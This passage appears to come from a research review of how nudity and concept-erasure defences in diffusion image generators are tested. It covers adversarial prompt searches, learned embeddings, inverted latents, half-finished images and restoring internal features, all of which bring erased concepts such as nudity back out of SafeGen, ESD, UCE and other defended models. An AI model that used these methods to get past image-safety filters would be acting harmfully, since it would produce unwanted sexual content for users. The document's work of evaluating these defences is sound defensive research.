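Fixed lists also allow direct comparisons. *AEGIS* (2026) reports how many body parts a detector found under many defences. Undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 252, SafeGen 44, and the version of Erased Stable Diffusion recommended for nudity 139. Because the paper lists each body part separately, readers can recalculate the totals. Without bellies, feet and armpits, the counts are 122, 25 and 67, so SafeGen's is still well below Erased Stable Diffusion's.

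If a defence fails on a fixed list of well-known prompts, nobody needs to search for new ones to show that it is unreliable. Shared prompt families also let different teams compare their results, which revealed the disagreements over SafeGen.

### A better protocol

A stronger test would start with a record of every prompt set the developers used to build or tune the defence. The testers would keep at least one prompt family and one kind of harm out of the building and tuning. They would also write some new prompts and keep them private until the test was over, so nobody could adjust a defence to fit them.

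The testers would then run the undefended generator and report the hit ratio for each family, from which they could work out how many prompts they need. To get about 100 unsafe images from FLUX.2-klein at one image per prompt, they would need about 3,100 prompts like I2P's but only about 330 like RevGen's.

Four families of 300 prompts, with 20 images per prompt, would require 24,000 images, or 48,000 with the undefended model included. At 5 to 28 seconds per image, generating all 48,000 would take roughly 65 to 375 hours on one processor. This is far more than most published tests require, but many research groups could run it. Researchers would report the result for each family, including the worst, with its margin of error, and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image. People would check a sample of both flagged and unflagged images.

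The testers would then run an adaptive test, fixing in advance how many images the search may generate, how many times it may call a language model, and whether it has access to the defended model's weights. Reporting the success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 images would show whether a defence stops the search or only slows it down. The testers would separately list proposals that failed to run. They would also run the same search with a harmless target and count how often the judge wrongly reported unsafe content, since a search that makes thousands of images will eventually find some that the judge mislabels as well as some that are actually unsafe.

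## Tests that do not depend on wording

Most adaptive tests still search for wording that gets past the defence. But a prompt-independent defence is claimed to block the visual features that a model needs to draw the unwanted content. If so, the model should not draw that content from any input, even a half-finished picture with no words. Testing without a prompt therefore checks the claim more directly than testing more prompts would.

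A test without words also sets a higher standard. A model could keep the ability to draw nudes but never draw one for any typed prompt. That model would fail the test, yet it would protect a website where users can only type. It would protect much less well if users could also upload pictures or run the model themselves.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two things erasure might do. In avoidance, the edited model steers away from a concept when prompted for it, but keeps the ability to draw it. In destruction, the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely under any input. Ordinary prompts can't separate the two, because a model that has lost the concept "dog" and one that only avoids it may both respond to "image of a dog" with a tidy picture of something else. An unedited model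 does much the same when given a string of random letters.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten objects, such as a church, a parachute and a garbage truck, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. UCE, RECE and ESD-x change the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the other layers. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on pictures of the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

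Four kinds of probe test whether a concept has been erased from an image generator. The first searches for an input that brings the concept back, either text or an encoding learned from pictures of the concept. The second gives the edited model visual context, either a picture with a missing part to fill in or an image that the original model has begun and the edited model must finish. The third adds extra random noise during generation. The fourth tracks what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

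The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and how often it recognised other concepts that the edit should not have affected. The half-made images come from the original model after 10 of 50 denoising steps.

| Method | Plain prompts | Learned input | Half-made image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
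| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with plain prompts, but a method can resist one kind of input and fail on another. With a learned input, UCE's rate rises from 4.4% to 71.2%, while STEREO's rises only from 0.0% to 6.3%. STEREO does worse with partly generated images, at 21.2%. Against RECE, the adversarial text search UnlearnDiffAtk brought the concept back in only 7.2% of its images, but the rate was 36.5% when RECE's model finished images after the original model had run just the first five steps.

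The three methods that best resisted the learned input also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised those concepts in 52.8% of STEREO's images, compared with 75.0% of UCE's. STEREO may therefore seem thorough partly because it weakens the model overall. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model equally weakened on every concept would still generate the erased one about half the time.

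The closest test of the argument for ignoring prompts is a comparison of two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion. They differ mainly in that ESD-u changes layers that don't read the prompt, while ESD-x changes the layers that do. Both use the same training formula, and Lu and colleagues trained each for 200 steps. Under a learned input, the erased concept still returned in 31.8% of ESD-u's images, compared with 65.9% of ESD-x's, and ESD-u did almost no more damage to unrelated concepts than ESD-x. Editing the layers that don't read the prompt therefore seems to help when the input is not an ordinary prompt, but it made little difference when the probe added noise.

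The fourth probe gives weaker evidence. As the erasure got stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one replacement for the concept, while ESD produced varied pictures. Lu and colleagues take a consistent replacement as a sign of destruction, but note that avoidance can also produce one. This probe would reveal little about SafeGen, which learns to replace nudity with a mosaic, so its replacement is consistent by design.

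### Learned embeddings and recovered noise

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared text, learned embeddings and inverted latents as inputs to Stable Diffusion 1.4. A learned embedding is an encoding fitted to a reference picture that takes the place of a word. An inverted latent is starting noise worked out backwards from a reference picture. Both also have everyday uses, such as adding a particular pet to a generator's vocabulary or editing a photograph.

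They tested Erased Stable Diffusion, UCE and Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts. Each method erased ten everyday categories, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks. An object detector then measured how often the erased category appeared:

| Input | Erased Stable Diffusion | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
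| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the defended model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent inverted on the defended model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's results show most clearly how much the type of input matters. Its adversarial training kept the rate near 15% for both kinds of text and for embeddings carried over from the original model, but the rate rose to 56.0% in an adaptive test, where the researchers learned the embeddings on the defended model itself. The hardest setting used an inverted latent and an empty prompt, and the erased category appeared in more than 92% of images for every method. The rate was still above 50% when the prompt named the erased object, which should have triggered the defence.

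An empty prompt is an especially hard case for these three methods, because each learned to suppress a concept in response to text. The high rates therefore show that the methods depend on the prompt, but they don't show how well a defence trained with blank text would work.

### Restoring features inside the model

One audit, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), tests the model's internal activity instead of its inputs. Shi, Wei and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a generator's activity as a short list of active features. SafeDIG uses the same tool. They trained the autoencoders on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that one set of features could describe both the original model and an edited copy. Comparing the two showed which features responded less to a concept after erasure.

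The researchers then set about 30 of those features to the original model's values while the edited model generated images, without changing its weights or prompt. As a control, they assigned the same values to randomly chosen features. The experiment is a diagnostic test and not a realistic attack, since anyone who has the original model can use it directly.

The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts, including nudity. Of the 78 combinations, 67 were suitable for testing. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the detection rate was at least 20 percentage points above the control's and the real features also did better in a statistical test. By this standard, they recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 combinations. They recovered objects and nudity in 26 of 28 combinations, but artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos in only 14 of 39. For nudity, detection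 rates ranged from 48% (ESD-u) to 77% across five methods, compared with 0–6% for the control.

A fresh test would probably give a total below 40. Shi and colleagues used two rules for choosing where to intervene, and the total takes the better result for each combination. Separately, the rules recovered 22 and 37. The researchers also made some design choices after seeing test results. When they fixed the settings in advance and made new images with UCE's cat-erased model, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none in the control. The same combination had scored 76% in the exploratory tests. A small trial on FLUX.1-schnell found the erased dog breed in 11 of 48 images, barely more than the control's 8.

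The detector could also count a texture as the whole object, since some images showed cat fur but no cat. In a separate sample from the cat test, people judged that 10 of 20 images showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 control images. So the effect is real in the cat test, but the audit doesn't establish how often it occurs.

### Retained knowledge or reconstruction?

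Many of these probes give the model information about the content it is supposed to have lost. Recovery might then measure how well the model can reconstruct a picture from that information, rather than how much of the content it has retained.

The objection is strongest for inpainting, where a model fills a hole in a picture. Lu and colleagues masked a 225 by 225 pixel square in a 512 by 512 picture, or about 19% of the area. Their classifier then examined the whole picture, including the unmasked 81%. It recognised the concept in 77.7% of the undefended model's pictures and in 61.7–69.1% of the edited models' pictures. Even the model edited by gradient ascent, which almost never drew the concept from a prompt, scored 61.7%. The surroundings probably account for most of these detections. Running the classifier on the same pictures with a plain grey square in the hole would show how many.

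The CLIP score that Lu and colleagues calculated for the filled square alone is better evidence. It was 29.5 for the undefended model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO, so the methods differ more inside the square than the classifier's results suggest.

The objection is weaker for half-made images. Every edited model received images from the same source, yet the concept appeared in 62.1% of the images finished by the UCE model and 3.2% of those finished by the gradient ascent model. So the half-made image alone was not enough to bring the concept back, although a generally weakened model may also be worse at finishing images.

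A learned embedding supplies less information than a latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoding of one word contains 768 numbers, while a latent contains 16,384. The decoder can turn a finished latent into a picture without the denoising network, so a latent can hold the whole image. An inverted latent looks like noise but can carry the same information.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *TINA+* that inversion can be misleading. They ran a standard version on a network with random weights, which had never learned to draw anything. The network still "reproduced" Van Gogh's style in 48% of cases and a celebrity's face in 86%. Weng and colleagues' main results don't include such a control, so the reproduction rates above 92% may partly reflect reconstruction by the inversion itself.

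Their own remedy, IRECE, adds to that suspicion. Partway through generation, it finds the region where the unwanted object is forming and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. In the hardest setting, this lowered the rates to 35.1% for Erased Stable Diffusion, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. Much of the information about the object may therefore have been in the supplied latent. But an undefended model with an empty prompt might also fill the replaced region with something else, so the experiment needs to include such a model for comparison.

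Xiang and colleagues changed their probe to penalise paths from noise to picture that don't behave like normal diffusion. False recoveries from the random network then fell to 0%, but the stricter probe still recovered nudity from eight erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 73.7–100% of cases. This makes it much harder to dismiss the results as a fault in the method. However, a random network is an easy control, because it can't remove noise sensibly and so incurs the penalty. A network that had learned to draw everything except nudity would remove noise normally, and might still rebuild a nude from a latent that contained one.

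Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, discuss the same difficulty. Inversion could rebuild even a scrambled picture of a church, though from a less likely starting point. They therefore measured how plausible the starting noise was, as well as whether the picture came back:

relative distance = D(E, N) / D(R, N)

N is the distribution of likelihoods for ordinary random noise. E and R are the same distributions for noise recovered from pictures of the erased concept and from everyday photographs. D measures how far apart two of these distributions are. A ratio of 1 means the pictures of the erased concept start from noise as likely as the noise behind the photographs, and a higher ratio means those pictures have become harder to generate. Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, including nudity, the highest ratio was 2.49, for Erased Stable Diffusion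 with parachutes. Many methods scored about the same as the undefended model.

This measure accounts for inversion's ability to rebuild almost anything. But nobody knows what ratio would indicate real forgetting unless they can compare it with the ratio for a model that never learned the concept.

The right control for all these probes would be a generator trained from scratch on the same data with the concept removed. Researchers would run the same probe on this control and on the edited model. Suppose the probe recovered the concept in 90% of cases from the edited model and 85% from the control. Only the five-point difference would be evidence of retained knowledge. If the control's figure were 10%, most of the recovery would come from what the edited model had kept.

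*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) also treats a retrained model as the ideal standard, but rules it out because retraining takes too much computation. The experiment would take less if it used a smaller generator and removed an everyday object. For nudity, Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a rough substitute because it was trained on filtered data, but it still produced some nudity and differs from version 1.4 in other ways.

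### Probes that supply no picture

Random noise contains no information about the erased concept, so if the concept returns when only the noise changes, it must come from the model. Lu and colleagues' noise probe tests for this. For each prompt, they generated 24 images and kept the one that CLIP scored as closest to the erased concept, so their headline figures overstate the risk from a single image.

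Their comparison of ordinary sampling methods is more relevant to normal use, because the prompts named the concept without specially searched wording or a supplied picture. With the usual sampler, which adds no noise after the start, the edited models rarely drew the erased concept. With another standard sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, the concept appeared in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. An operator who tested a defence with one sampler and deployed it with another could therefore get a much higher failure rate than expected.

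*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) finds that standard erasure weakens the strongest responses to a concept but leaves other ordinary random starts that still activate it. This is another reason to test each prompt with several random starts.

### Implications for SafeGen and DUO

The tests by Lu and colleagues, the tests by Xiang and colleagues, M-ErasureBench and the sparse autoencoder audit don't include SafeGen or DUO. Lu and colleagues also tested no sexual concepts. Any conclusion about SafeGen or DUO from these tests is therefore an inference from other methods, most of which start from a concept's name.

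That difference could favour SafeGen and DUO. Both were trained on noisy versions of unsafe pictures, so a half-made nude image resembles their training data. SafeGen was also trained with a blank prompt. Guidance has no effect when the prompt is blank, so SafeGen's correction should stay the same size as in training. If any defence can pass a test without words, these two should be among the better candidates. DUO also largely withstood a learned input in its developers' nudity tests.

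*Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) provides direct but mixed evidence about SafeGen. A nudity detector flagged only 17–18% of the pictures SafeGen produced from image inputs, while a broader check for unsafe content flagged 47–96%.

In a more informative experiment, both defended models would finish nude images that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 had partly generated, once with blank text and once with a harmless prompt, and people would judge the results. If SafeGen produced a mosaic with blank text but a nude with the harmless prompt, its edit would have learned the right visual features, and the failure would come from how the prompt changes the correction. If it produced a nude in both cases, the edit would not have blocked those features even under its own training conditions.
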